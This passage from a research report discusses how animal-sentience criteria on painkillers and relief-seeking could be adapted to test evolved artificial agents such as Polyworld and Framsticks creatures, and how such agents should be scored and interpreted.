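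The grooming results are relevant to criterion 4, but lidocaine might only have blocked a reflex. The choice of chamber is harder to explain as a reflex, because the octopuses made it hours later, without a new injection, and a reflex to acid would not steer them towards a striped wall. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* gives another reason to value criterion 8, which is that it lets researchers predict what an animal in pain should do. Without such a prediction, they could interpret many changes in behaviour as pain relief after the fact.

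In rodents, drugs can remove learned avoidance without reducing reflexes. Rodents avoid a chamber where they have received an injection of formalin or acetic acid. *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* describes two drugs that removed this avoidance at doses too low to reduce the nociceptive responses.

The octopus's rating on criterion 8 later fell because Crook had no group that received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine. Octopuses in that group might also have preferred the second chamber, simply because the acid had taken effect in the other one. According to *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*, nobody had reported testing whether crabs and their relatives would give themselves a painkiller or make a sacrifice to reach one.

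### Painkillers written in code

A programmer can imitate a local anaesthetic by setting a creature's damage input to zero, and an analgesic such as morphine by reducing the weight on that input. The nearest thing to a mood-altering drug is a change to a variable that affects many responses at once.

The four-legged agent from the limb-injury experiment shows what each change does. It puts a load of *f*(4 − 20*D*) on each leg, where *D* is the leg's damage and *f* is the logistic curve. Suppose one leg has damage of 0.3 and the other three are healthy.

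| Change to the code | Load on the injured leg | Load on each healthy leg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Injured leg's damage input set to 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Weight on damage cut from 20 to 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Every weight and bias cut to a quarter | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The simulated anaesthetic stops the limp, and the simulated analgesic nearly does, although damage of 0.8 would still halve the load. Both results can be predicted from the formula. If a damage signal causes a response, removing the signal will remove the response, so almost any agent that reacts to damage would pass this test.

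In the last row of the table, the change has weakened everything the agent does, so the healthy legs carry less weight. The injured leg carries three times as much as before, and a tester who watched only that leg might wrongly conclude that the limp had eased. A drug can also clearly affect an animal without relieving any pain. *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* (Barr and Elwood, 2024) reported that morphine altered several of the crabs' behaviours, including how much they pressed against the sides of their enclosure. The morphine did not reduce how much they rubbed a leg injected with acid, or make them put that leg back on the floor.

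An agent in Polyworld receives a health-energy reading of zero as it dies, so setting this input to zero would do the opposite of what an anaesthetic does. To mimic an anaesthetic, the tester would have to hold the reading at its level before the attack, which is the same procedure as the input clamping described earlier.

A simulated drug is more informative when the network has a memory. If a self-exciting neuron keeps an injured leg at rest, the agent may continue to limp after its damage input falls to zero. The tester would then know that the limp depends on a stored state and could look for the neurons that store it. An agent that has been attacked might also become slower to feed, mate and explore. Reducing the activity of one group of neurons would show whether a single internal state causes all three changes, which is hard to tell from the wiring of 200 neurons.

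Even then, people can report that lidocaine or morphine has eased their pain, but there are no such reports for a simulated drug that cuts the weight on a damage input from 20 to 5. Simulated drugs can show which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but not whether the behaviour has anything to do with pain.

### Simulated gas

An animal can also meet criterion 4 through chemicals that it makes itself. *Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of soldiers who do not notice their wounds at first, because severe stress can temporarily suppress pain. Octopuses met the criterion through tests with lidocaine instead. Researchers had found opioids and serotonin in octopuses and their relatives, but had not directly linked either to the pathways that carry injury signals. Testers cannot use real drugs on evolved agents, but they can look for internal signals that do a similar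 job.

Neuromodulation is the general name for such signals, which change how other neurons respond or learn instead of directly driving an action. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Husbands, Smith and colleagues (1998) built it into robot controllers called GasNets, named after nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through real brains. Each neuron in a GasNet has a position on a plane. When a neuron becomes active enough, it may emit one of two simulated gases, which spreads to nearby neurons whether or not they are connected to it. The gas builds up and decays gradually, at a rate set by the genes.

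The gas changes the steepness of a neuron's response. A neuron's output is

*y* = tanh(*k* × *total input* + *b*)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, *b* is the bias and *k* is the steepness. One gas raises *k* and the other lowers it, through a series of values between −4 and 4. For a total input of 0.5 and no bias, the output is 0.46 when *k* is 1, 0.12 when *k* is 0.25, and 0 when *k* is 0. When *k* is −1 the output is −0.46, so the neuron now responds in the opposite direction.

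The robots had to drive to a white triangle and ignore a rectangle while the lights flickered. The team tested two ways of encoding the wiring, running evolution ten times with gas and ten times without for each. With gas, reliable controllers took an average of 1,305 generations to evolve under one encoding and 970 under the other. Without gas, they took 3,305 and 5,340. The last figure is an underestimate because it includes four runs that the team stopped at 10,000 generations. *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity* attributes the advantage to the wide range of speeds at which the gases act. On another shape-recognition task, however, GasNets evolved less readily than continuous-time recurrent networks.

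The gases never altered a response to harm, because the task involved no damage and the controllers received only the brightness of a few pixels. But a gas could act as a painkiller. If a neuron received a damage signal, a gas that lowered *k* would weaken the neuron's response, then silence it, and with more gas reverse it, so the robot might drive towards whatever was injuring it. Husbands and colleagues stress that their "gas" is only an analogy, so a tester shouldn't give a GasNet credit for resembling brain chemistry.

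### Neurons that control learning

Neuromodulation can also control when a network learns. In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios* (2008), Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues let evolution add two sorts of neuron to a network. Standard neurons pass on activity as usual, while modulatory neurons set how fast their targets' connections change:

Δ*w* = tanh(*m*/2) × *δ*

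Here *m* is the total modulatory signal that a neuron receives, and *δ* is the change that an evolved learning rule would make to one of its connections. If *m* is 0, the connection doesn't change. If *m* is 2, the connection changes by 0.76*δ*, and if *m* is −2, it changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The agents lived in a simulated T-shaped maze, with a reward of 1.0 at the end of one arm and 0.2 at the end of the other. Each agent had to collect a reward and return home 100 times in its life, and the larger reward moved after about 50 trips. A harder maze had two successive turns and four ends, and agents made 200 trips in it. In the simple maze, networks with modulatory neurons did only slightly better than networks that learned all the time, but in the harder one they did much better and came close to the best possible average of 195.2.

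When the team disabled modulation in the best networks, the agents could still steer along corridors and crashed no more often than before. But most of them turned only one way, and none could learn where the larger reward was. A tester would hope to find a similar selective effect with harm, where removing one signal abolishes the learning but leaves the basic reflexes intact.

These agents did not learn from harm either. A crash lowered their score by 0.4 points, but the score only affected which genomes the program copied, and the network received no input about the crash. Later work has also concentrated on reward. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2024), in *Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules*, evolved foraging agents whose learning depends on a reward signal. Kanagawa and Doya's agents do learn from a penalty for seeing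 a predator. That learning alone does not meet criterion 4, which requires a signal other than the threat to change how the agent responds to the threat.

A single inhibitory connection could imitate the effect of an internal painkiller in the wounded soldier. The Polyworld bite detector described earlier outputs 0.80 after a bite that takes 0.30 of health-energy. If the sight of an attacker subtracts 5 from the detector's total input, the output falls to 0.03, and the agent ignores the bite until the attacker has gone. This is only one reflex blocking another, which Birch's team rejects as evidence under criterion 5.

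A fairer test would require one signal that alters several responses to damage together, such as flight, limping and learning, without affecting feeding or mating. The tester could injure copies of an agent with and without an attacker nearby, then silence the suspected modulator. If the modulator was suppressing the responses while the attacker was near, they should all return at once.

### A patch that numbs without healing

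Criterion 8 is easier to adapt because the tester can put the painkiller in the agent's world. Suppose the four-legged agent can see a blue patch on the ground. Stepping on the patch sets its damage inputs to zero for the next 100 steps, but the wound remains. The tester then checks whether an injured agent learns to go there.

If the numbing patch had been there while the agents evolved, selection would usually have removed any preference for it, because a numb agent would put its full weight on the injured leg and lose the leg. Ignoring the wound helps only near the end of an agent's life, so selection might favour agents that seek the patch when old. That behaviour would be no evidence that they wanted relief, since selection would have favoured it for the few extra steps they could take on the injured leg.

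The patch should therefore appear only after evolution has finished, just as octopuses evolved without lidocaine. In nature, a damage signal usually fades because the danger has passed or the wound is healing, so an animal that repeats whatever it did just before the signal faded will tend to do well. A painkiller makes the signal fade without either benefit. If an agent has evolved to learn in a similar way, it should also repeat whatever it did just before the patch reduced the signal.

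Polyworld's Hebbian rule can't reinforce behaviour for ending damage, but a rule with one modulatory neuron could. Suppose the neuron's signal is *m* = 10 × (the fall in the damage reading). If stepping on the patch lowers an agent's reading from 0.3 to 0, *m* is 3, and the connection from seeing blue to walking forward changes by tanh(1.5) × *δ*, or about 0.91*δ*. A healthy agent's reading doesn't fall, so *m* is 0 and the connection doesn't change. If *δ* is positive, injured agents will learn to approach the patch and healthy ones won't.

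If this happened without anyone designing it, the tester would have learned that selection had produced an agent that works to end a damage signal. But criterion 8 seems compelling in an octopus partly because the behaviour suggests a rich state behind it, and here one extra neuron can produce the behaviour. As with a local anaesthetic, the result would show only that the agent is motivated to end the signal.

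A harder version would imitate a drug that acts on the brain. The patch would silence the modulatory neuron but leave the damage input and the limp unchanged. The simple agent should then fail, because the patch switches off the neuron it needs in order to learn to return. To pass, an agent would need another part of its network to detect that the modulatory neuron had been silenced.

### Excluding attraction to the place

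An agent may spend time on the patch for reasons unrelated to relief. The one-neuron agent from the first example of flight moves at a speed of 0.80 when it has damage of 0.8, and at 0.27 when it has none. If it wanders onto the patch while injured, it slows to 0.27 and takes three times as long to cross it as it would to cross ordinary ground. Healthy copies move at 0.27 everywhere. The agents would therefore seem to prefer the patch only when injured, though they can't learn and don't steer.

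For this reason, the final test should take place with the patch switched off, as Crook's took place without lidocaine. The tester should record which way the agents turn, not how long they stay. Training needs at least four groups of identical copies:

| Agents | Effect of the blue patch during training | Result if the agents value relief |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | Silences the damage signal | They turn towards blue |
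| Injured | None | No new preference |
| Healthy | Silences the damage signal | No new preference |
| Injured | Heals the wound but holds the damage signal steady | No new preference |

The injured agents with an inactive patch correspond to the group missing from Crook's experiment. The healthy agents show whether blue is attractive in itself, and half of each group should train with another colour in case the agents inherited a liking for one. In the last group, the patch heals the agent without changing its damage reading, so an agent that prefers the patch must be responding to something other than that reading. This condition would be almost impossible to arrange with animals.

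After training, the tester should let some agents heal and test them again. The simple modulatory network would still send them to the patch, because nothing in it links the learned preference to a current injury. An agent that wants relief should lose interest in the patch once healed. To test whether injured agents put relief ahead of other needs, the tester can place food at the far end of the arena and increase the amount until they choose it. Healthy copies with the same energy level should give up much less food for the patch, or none.

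### Whether a robot could need a painkiller

Sharkey argues that robots lack the living bodies and nervous systems that pain requires, and writes that using analgesics on them "would make no sense". An engineer who takes a robot apart to repair it has no reason to worry about hurting it. That follows if robots can't feel pain, but it is a poor reason for not running the tests. Sharkey counts relief by painkillers among the scientific signs of pain in animals, and cites experiments in which trout injected with bee venom or vinegar stopped acting distressed after morphine. Researchers who assumed that fish feel nothing would have had the same reason not to run those experiments.

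Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. On their view, a painkiller is anything that weakens the state that plays the role of pain, whether it is a molecule or a line of code. The philosopher Michael Tye imagines a robot rabbit whose internal states make it respond to injury as a real rabbit would, and thinks we should assume that it is conscious. The idea that very different nervous systems could produce the same mental state, called multiple realisation, is controversial even for animals. *Designing Brains for Pain* argues that an octopus could feel pain in all the situations where it avoids harm only if several separate regions of its brain each produced pain, and that this is unlikely.

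The functionalist reply makes it reasonable to look for a painkiller in software, but setting an input to zero doesn't count as finding one. Functionalists need evidence of a state that plays the role of pain, and removing the input would also stop a reflex, which needs no such state.

The drug part of criterion 4 is therefore undefined for evolved agents, and a software imitation of it is too easy to pass. The part about internal modulators still applies, as does all of criterion 8 if the tester builds the numbing patch. No one appears to have tested either on Polyworld agents or on Framsticks creatures with touch sensors and looped networks, so both criteria are "untested" for them. The grid-world agents are also "untested" on criterion 4, but criterion 8 is "shown absent" for them because they have no memory and can't learn where relief is. Adamatzky's two swimmers fail both criteria because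 they can't sense harm. Both criteria are undefined for the GasNet robots, the maze agents and the wheeled robots, which have no injury to relieve.

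## Scoring the agents and reading the result

No published experiment shows that an evolved agent meets any of the eight criteria, so the scorecard below marks none of them as "met". The agents differ only in why they score nothing. The reason matters because the grading scheme draws different conclusions about animals that have failed the tests and animals that nobody has tested.

### The scorecard

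The verdicts are original to this report, and the closest published work deals with other kinds of machine. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes how a designed agent might pass a place-preference test, and *The Pain Axis* (2026) applies signs of pain from animal research to language models.

The Polyworld column describes an evolved agent with internal neurons. The Framsticks column describes a creature with touch receptors, at least one other sense and a looped network. The robot is the one that Floreano and Mondada evolved to return to its charger, which is probably the best-documented single evolved robot. (The two robots that recovered from broken legs don't qualify, because neither had an evolved neural controller.)

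The confidence levels follow the scale in *Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), the LSE team's reply to its critics. The scale runs from very high confidence that an animal fails a criterion to very high confidence that it satisfies it, with very low confidence in the middle for cases with no evidence either way. An "untested" cell below is therefore rated very low, or low if there is some hint that the agent would pass. An "undefined" cell has no level because there is nothing to be confident about.

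| Criterion | Polyworld agent | Framsticks creature | Homing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Shown absent, very high: its only gauge of damage also falls with hunger | Untested, very low: nobody has looked for a neuron that responds only near breaking pressure | Undefined: nothing can injure it |
| 2. Integrative regions | Untested, low: researchers have measured whole networks but not found a combining group | Untested, very low: it has the senses, but nobody has tested whether it combines them | Untested, low: its route depended on location and battery, but nobody has isolated the neurons responsible |
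| 3. Connecting pathways | Shown absent, very high: it has no nociceptors to connect | Untested, very low: nobody has traced a touch signal inward | Undefined: it has no damage signal to trace |
| 4. Painkillers and modulators | Untested, very low: nobody has looked for a signal that dulls its responses to damage | Untested, very low: the same | Undefined: it has no response to injury |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Untested, very low: nobody has varied threat and food separately | Untested, very low: nobody has set food against pressure | Undefined: it balances time against energy, not injury |
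| 6. Flexible self-protection | Undefined: its body has no parts | Untested, very low: nobody has tested whether it guards a stick | Undefined: its body doesn't break |
| 7. Associative learning | Untested, very low: nobody has published a conditioning experiment | Untested, very low: loops could hold a memory, but nobody has tested for one | Undefined: it meets no harm to learn about |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller | Untested, very low: nobody has offered it relief | Untested, very low: the same | Undefined: it has no injury to relieve |

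### Which agent the score describes

The Framsticks column would be different for the two swimmers that Adamatzky bred. They can sense only their balance, which shows that they meet none of the eight criteria. Under the grading scheme, sentience is therefore unlikely in the swimmers but unknown in the creature with touch receptors. These creatures all run on the same software, so a single score for "Framsticks" would leave out one of these results.

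Scoring a whole population can make it seem to have a combination of abilities that few of its agents have. Suppose 60% of the agents in a Polyworld population weigh threat against food and 60% learn from being bitten. A reviewer might credit the population with both abilities, but as few as 20% of the agents may have both. This overlap can't be measured if different agents take the two tests.

Animal researchers can't easily avoid combining results from different animals into one score. The evidence of nociceptors in octopuses that Birch and colleagues reviewed comes from at least three species, and some of the experiments required cutting off an arm. A software tester can copy one agent and use a fresh copy for each test, even if the test destroys it. The score then describes a single agent, and the tester can report separately how much of the population resembles it.

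At the other extreme, one could score everything a platform might produce. Framsticks users can script their own receptors and neurons, so a programmer could probably build a creature to satisfy almost any of the criteria. Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines*, says that simple machines could easily meet all eight. If that is right, every sufficiently flexible simulator would get full marks on this basis, even if nobody had ever run it, because the score would describe what programmers can do.

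The most informative unit is therefore one agent with known connection weights, from a known version of the software.

### Pooling animals and pooling robots

The LSE team chose not to score species one at a time. There are about 15,000 species of decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives), and scientists have studied very few of them for signs of sentience. If each species needed its own evidence, most would be placed in the lowest band only because nobody had studied them. Birch and colleagues call this requirement a misapplication of their framework, and point out that nobody applies it to mammals, although much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats.

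This kind of pooling works because related species inherited much of their anatomy from a common ancestor, but how closely related they must be is debatable. Comstock (2022), in *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?*, suggests that pain may not be common to all decapods. The evidence for pain looks stronger in the suborder that contains crabs and lobsters than in the one that contains penaeid shrimps, where the supposed painkillers may only have made the animals drowsy.

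Separate evolutionary runs usually have no common ancestor at all. Each begins with its own random genomes, and runs by different research groups may not even use the same kind of genome. Consider what a careless reviewer could do with the robots and simulated agents described so far. The homing robot switches between two needs, the maze agents have modulatory neurons, Izquierdo and Harvey's agents learn which temperature goes with food, and Bongard's robot works out which of its legs is short. Credit these as criteria 5, 4, 7 and 6, add them up, and "evolved robots" have four criteria and substantial evidence of sentience. No robot has all four abilities. (None of the four results should count anyway, since none involved a response to a harm that the agent could sense.)

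Some runs, such as Williams's Legacy runs, do share an ancestor, but the programmer built in whatever their agents have in common from it.

A tester can still use runs with identical settings to estimate how often selection produces an ability. Only 2% of the runs by Pontes and colleagues evolved any reversal learning, and pooling them as if they were related species would attribute the ability to every run. Pooling agents within a single run is more defensible, because they are related and a tester can look up exactly how closely.

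### Counting criteria that have no meaning

The grading scheme has no rule for a criterion that makes no sense for the agent. Seven criteria make no sense for the homing robot, so it shows how much the choice of rule can change the result.

Suppose a tester isolates a group of the robot's neurons and finds that they combine light-sensor readings with the battery level. The robot now meets criterion 2, and the other seven remain undefined.

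| Treatment of the seven undefined criteria | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 1 of 8 | Sentience unlikely |
| Leave them out of the total | 1 of 1, which scales up to 8 of 8 | Very strong |
| Replace them, with a low battery standing in for injury | 4 of 8 | Substantial |

The first method scores a robot that can't be hurt as if it had been hurt and hadn't responded. The second gives it a higher score than the octopus has ever had, from only one result. Leaving out the seven criteria without scaling up the score doesn't help, because a count of one puts the robot back in the lowest band.

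The third method counts the battery reading as the nociceptor (criterion 1), its route to the combining neurons as the pathway (criterion 3), and the robot's choice between staying out and recharging as the trade-off (criterion 5). Together with criterion 2, the robot then meets four criteria. This substitution treats hunger as injury, but it shows how easily a lenient choice of equivalents can raise a machine's rating by two bands.

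Some replacement may be unavoidable. When a commentator proposed applying the framework to artificial intelligence, Crump and colleagues welcomed the idea but warned that the reasons behind the criteria might not hold outside evolved biological systems. They wanted each criterion assessed in depth first and changed where necessary. For the homing robot, a stricter replacement would be to add real damage and a sensor for it, then evolve the controller again. Seven criteria would become untested, and the result would be "unknown". That score would apply only to the new robot, since the original would still have neither the damage nor the sensor.

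It seems best to give no band to an agent for which most of the criteria are undefined, and to state the number of undefined criteria beside any other score. Only one criterion is undefined for Polyworld, so it matters little whether that criterion is counted as unmet or left out. A Polyworld agent that met five criteria would score five of eight or five of seven. Five of seven is equivalent to about 5.7 of eight, which is in the same band as five.

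The robot's column also reflects the framework's focus on pain. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* argues that legal protection must cover more than pain, and that the LSE criteria need a second framework to map the rest of an animal's experience. Crump and colleagues don't assume that every sentient animal feels pain. A robot that can't be injured but must keep finding its charger is an extreme case. If it felt anything, it would more likely feel hunger than pain, and seven of the eight criteria would not detect hunger.

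### Missing evidence and missing receptors

Birch and colleagues never had high confidence that an animal in their review failed a criterion, because the evidence was thin whenever one fell short. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026) reports the same pattern. The reviewers had chosen animals that seemed plausible candidates for sentience, and they say they might well have been confident that jellyfish failed some criteria. Crump and colleagues add that negative results are hard to publish, so they may have missed some failures.

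It is also hard to prove that an animal lacks a feature. Reviews between 2013 and 2015 called nociceptors in octopuses and their relatives "likely, but not proven". Experimenters then recorded from more nerves, and by 2021 the LSE team had very high confidence that octopuses have nociceptors. A reviewer who had failed octopuses on this criterion because of the earlier lack of proof would have been wrong.

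The Polyworld program contains a complete list of an agent's inputs that anyone can read, so nobody will later discover a nociceptor that was overlooked. The closest parallel among animals is the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose neurons have all been mapped.

Reading the code can show that an agent lacks a sensor, or that its network has no way to store a memory, which is why the grid-world agents fail criterion 7. But when the parts are all present, the code doesn't reveal how the agent uses them. A looped network of 200 neurons might or might not learn from a bite, so the tester has to run the experiment and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

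This difference separates "unknown" from "unlikely" in the lowest band of the grading scheme. The table applies this distinction to the agents and gives the highest result each could still reach.

| Agent | Criteria still open | Result now | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyworld agent | 5 | Unknown | Strong |
| Framsticks creature with touch receptors | 8 | Unknown | Very strong |
| Homing robot | 1 | No band | No band |
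| Adamatzky's swimmers | 0 | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The scheme thus reaches a firmer conclusion about a simulated swimmer than about the nautilus, which met one criterion in both cephalopod reviews and remains "unknown". That seems right, because biologists have barely studied the nautilus, while we already know for certain whether the swimmers can detect an injury.

The scheme is less clear for Polyworld, because it has no rule for cases where some of the remaining criteria are absent and others uncertain. "Unknown" is the sensible reading while five are open. An agent that met all five would match true crabs, which also meet five. But the crabs would deserve more caution, because their other three criteria are uncertain and might yet be met, while two of the agent's are permanently absent and one has no meaning for it. Birch and colleagues say that extra caution may be warranted when many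 indicators are uncertain rather than absent, but a count of the criteria met doesn't capture that difference.

### The roundworm test

A more basic objection is that some supposed signs of pain may not indicate pain at all. Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, argues that an experiment is valid only if the harmful stimulus causes pain and the pain causes the behaviour that the researcher measures. If nociception could produce the behaviour by itself, the experiment is no evidence that the animal can feel pain.

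A sign that fails this test can still be useful. For example, researchers measure how much pain a laboratory rat is in from the shape of its eyes, nose, cheeks and whiskers. This works well if the rat feels pain and grimaces more as the pain gets worse. But the grimace is close to a reflex, so it is poor evidence that an animal can feel pain at all.

Irvine uses the roundworm as a contrast case. She assumes that the worm feels nothing, and admits that this may beg the question. On that assumption, any supposed sign of pain that the worm shows can't distinguish pain from nociception. Morphine makes worms less inclined to avoid dangerous heat. Worms can also learn to avoid an odour that was paired with acid, and the effect lasts up to 24 hours in an animal that lives two or three weeks.

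Irvine applied this test to 14 signs that Lynne Sneddon and colleagues listed in 2014, many of which resemble the LSE criteria. Only one sign, learning to avoid the place where the harm occurred, received a plain "yes". Goldfish can do this, which suggests that they have some internal map of the tank, whereas the worm just moves to where the odour is weaker. Trade-offs got a "depends" because the worm makes simple ones, and Irvine would accept only those that compare many kinds of information. Wound-guarding was "unclear". Responses to painkillers added no evidence, since every animal with a system for detecting harm seems to have another for damping it.

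The same test would work in software, where the single neuron that weighs reward against threat could replace the worm. The neuron is a better contrast case because few people would say that assuming it feels nothing begs the question. If it passed a version of a criterion, testers would need to make that version stricter before using it on an evolved agent.

### Overlap and weights

Irvine's (2022) commentary on the LSE framework, *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, argues that the eight criteria overlap too much to be counted separately. Meeting criterion 3 guarantees meeting criteria 1 and 2. A convincing trade-off is indirect evidence of criterion 3, and so of the first two. Criterion 8 largely repeats the learning and trade-off criteria, with a painkiller as the reward.

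Some of these links don't hold for evolved agents. A Polyworld agent could pass criterion 5 without any nociceptors, by weighing the sight of a red attacker against food. The overlap among failures is a bigger problem. The swimmers' eight absences come from only two facts, that they can't sense harm and that they have a single sense, so the eight aren't separate findings. The homing robot's seven undefined criteria all come from the fact that nothing can injure it.

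Irvine also says that the roundworm meets three criteria, enough for "substantial evidence", although it fails criterion 2 and probably isn't sentient. Crump and colleagues reply that the bands are a default that anyone may depart from by giving a reason. Failing other criteria is such a reason, so they think the worm shows the framework working as intended. They accept that the criteria overlap, but prefer a long and varied list to relying on one or two signs, because researchers don't agree on which signs are best.

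The same disagreement is Crump and colleagues' main reason for not giving the criteria numerical weights. Two commentaries asked for weights, but the commentators disagreed about whether to favour the organisation of the nervous system, flexible behaviour, learning or the valuing of painkillers. Even if everyone agreed that criterion 8 is better evidence than criterion 1, nobody would know how much better. Crump and colleagues don't object to weights in principle, but they say too little is currently known to set them.

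Weighting the criteria would not change the present scorecard, since a score of zero stays at zero. Weights could matter later, perhaps by favouring the agents, which a sceptic about machines would not expect. Suppose criterion 8 counts double, criterion 1 counts half and the rest count as one, for a maximum of 8.5 points. True crabs, which meet criteria 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, would score 4.5 points, or 53%. A Polyworld agent that met every criterion it still could (2, 4, 5, 7 and 8) would score 6 points, or 71%. Without weights, each would score five points.

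## What a met criterion says about sentience

Suppose a Polyworld agent passes one of these experiments. After training, it flees a blue patch that used to precede bites, while a copy that encountered the patch and the bites at unrelated times ignores the patch. The tester now knows that the agent learns from harm, and changes one criterion on the scorecard from "untested" to "met". Whether this result makes it more likely that the agent feels harm depends on an inference that welfare scientists routinely make about animals, but that may not hold for software.

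### From a sign to a probability

The inference has three premises:

1. The sign accompanies felt pain in humans and other mammals.
2. The evolved agent shows the sign.
3. Nothing else known about the agent cancels the support that the sign provides.

If all three are true, the agent is more likely to feel pain than it seemed before the test. They don't determine how much more likely, and the increase can be too small to matter.

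Only people can describe their pain, so the link between a sign and a feeling has to come from them, as Crump, Gibbons and colleagues point out in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (2023). *A History of Pain Studies* notes that it is circular to call a stimulus "painful" to an animal and then infer pain from the animal's reaction to it.

According to Sharkey, people born unable to feel pain injure themselves repeatedly and make the injuries worse by failing to guard and rest the damaged part. This is some evidence that guarding depends on feeling pain. But some of these people also lack working receptors for harm, so guarding may depend on the nociceptive signal rather than the feeling.

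It isn't enough for a sign to accompany pain, since every mammal in pain also has a heartbeat. The sign has to be more common in systems that feel than in systems that don't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

ratio = (chance that a sentient system shows the sign) / (chance that an insentient system shows it)

When a system meets a criterion, the odds that it is sentient equal the odds before the test multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the share of sentient systems that show the sign divided by the share of insentient ones that do. A starting probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If 80% of sentient systems and 8% of insentient ones show the sign, the ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 10 to 99 and the probability to about 9%. If 88% of sentient systems and 80% of insentient ones show it, the ratio is 1.1 and the probability rises only to about 1.1%.

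| Probability before the test | After a sign with a ratio of 1.1 | After a sign with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 30% | 32% | 81% |

Meeting the same criterion can make sentience probable in an animal that was already a good candidate, but leave it very unlikely in an agent that wasn't.

Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. In the second example, 12% of sentient systems and 20% of insentient ones lack the sign. A failure multiplies the odds of sentience by 0.6, which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.6%, a bigger change than a pass would make.

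All these percentages are invented. To measure a real ratio, researchers would need a set of systems known to be insentient, and there is no such set that everyone accepts.

### Signs in systems that probably feel nothing

The closest thing to such a collection is in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review by Mason and Lavery (2022) of the evidence on pain in fish. They gathered findings on plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, "decerebrate" mammals and birds (surgeons have removed their cerebrum), and humans who are asleep, anaesthetised or otherwise unaware of a stimulus. They call these "S.P.U.D. subjects". They warn that a sceptic could accept that a fish shows every response on their list and still think it no more sentient than a plant.

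Some of the responses look a lot like the LSE criteria.

| Criterion | What the subjects did | How it compares with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Morphine weakened tail withdrawal in rats with severed spines; lidocaine dulled a mimosa plant's reaction to a lit match | The drugs may only have damped a reflex |
| 5 | Decerebrate rats took in more sugar solution when short of food | They weren't accepting any harm to get it |
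| 6 | Decerebrate rats turned to an injury and licked or bit it | They stopped as soon as the harmful stimulus did |
| 7 | Decerebrate cats learned which of two tones preceded a shock, and relearned when the tones swapped roles | It fits the 2021 wording and includes reversal |
| 8 | Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine that they said they couldn't feel | They weren't injured, and the experimenters had told them what to do |

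Most of these responses don't meet the LSE team's requirements, so they don't show that the criteria are worthless. The evidence weakens criterion 7 the most, even in its stricter form, because decerebrate cats can do reversal learning, and decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people can learn to associate events separated by a gap in time.

Mason and Lavery admit that their comparison rests on assumptions. People who report seeing nothing may still have faint awareness. Temporarily unconscious members of a conscious species may also be a poor guide to a species that was never conscious.

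Tomasik (2014) suggests in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that parts of a human brain may be conscious "to themselves", and that we don't notice because those parts don't control speech or memory. If that were true of a severed spinal cord, the cord couldn't serve as an insentient control. But nobody knows how to check, and a researcher who took the possibility seriously in every case would have no controls left. It seems more sensible to accept the S.P.U.D. subjects as a rough baseline and to doubt that any sign they show is evidence of sentience.

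Tasks that these subjects fail may be a better guide. Rats that had lost only the cortex learned to climb onto a platform to escape from water, but decerebrate rats did not. People with blindsight can respond to objects that they say they can't see, and they open their fingers to the right width when they reach for one. They can't do this if they have to wait two seconds after the object appears. Mason and Lavery therefore recommend tests of working memory and of learning arbitrary new actions.

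An artificial network needs only one self-exciting neuron to hold a signal for two seconds. A memory test could therefore separate aware from unaware people very well and still provide almost no evidence about whether an evolved agent is aware, because a likelihood ratio measured in mammals applies only to them.

### Robots built to flinch

Engineers can also produce signs of pain on purpose. Sharkey describes a robot tortoise that pulls its head and limbs into its shell when a child hits it, and a childlike robot that winces when someone presses too hard on its touch sensor. In *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (2022), Feng and Zeng gave a small humanoid robot a network modelled on brain regions involved in pain. When a black object struck the robot's arm, it activated the pain module, and the robot learned to avoid the object on sight. A generous assessor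 might count this as meeting criterion 7.

In papers published in 2016 and 2019, the insect biologist Shelley Adamo used robots like these to question whether pain-like behaviour in insects is good evidence of pain. If a robot can behave this way without feeling anything, a fly could too.

The objection refutes the claim that the behaviour proves sentience. It weakens less the claim that the behaviour makes sentience more probable, because behaviour that sometimes occurs without sentience can still be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely this particular creature would be to behave this way without being sentient, and knowing how the behaviour arose helps us estimate that.

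Smids (2020), whose argument Sharkey reports, makes the same point about a robot dog that yelps when someone kicks it. The dog most likely yelps because an engineer programmed it to. We also know it lacks the nerves and brain that allow real dogs to feel pain, and Smids thinks all such evidence should count.

An evolved agent may limp on an injured leg because its ancestors left more offspring when they limped. This explanation doesn't compete with the idea that the agent feels pain, at least not in the way that an engineer's program for limping would. Selection also explains why crabs protect their wounds, and pain could be what makes them do it.

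The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Tests of Animal Consciousness are Tests of Machine Consciousness* (2023) that the most reliable animal tests also work for machines, provided nobody built the machine ad hoc to pass them. An agent that evolved under a formula rewarding only distance or offspring plausibly meets that condition. The agent in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) would need closer examination, because its designers decided how it would work.

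### The gaming problem

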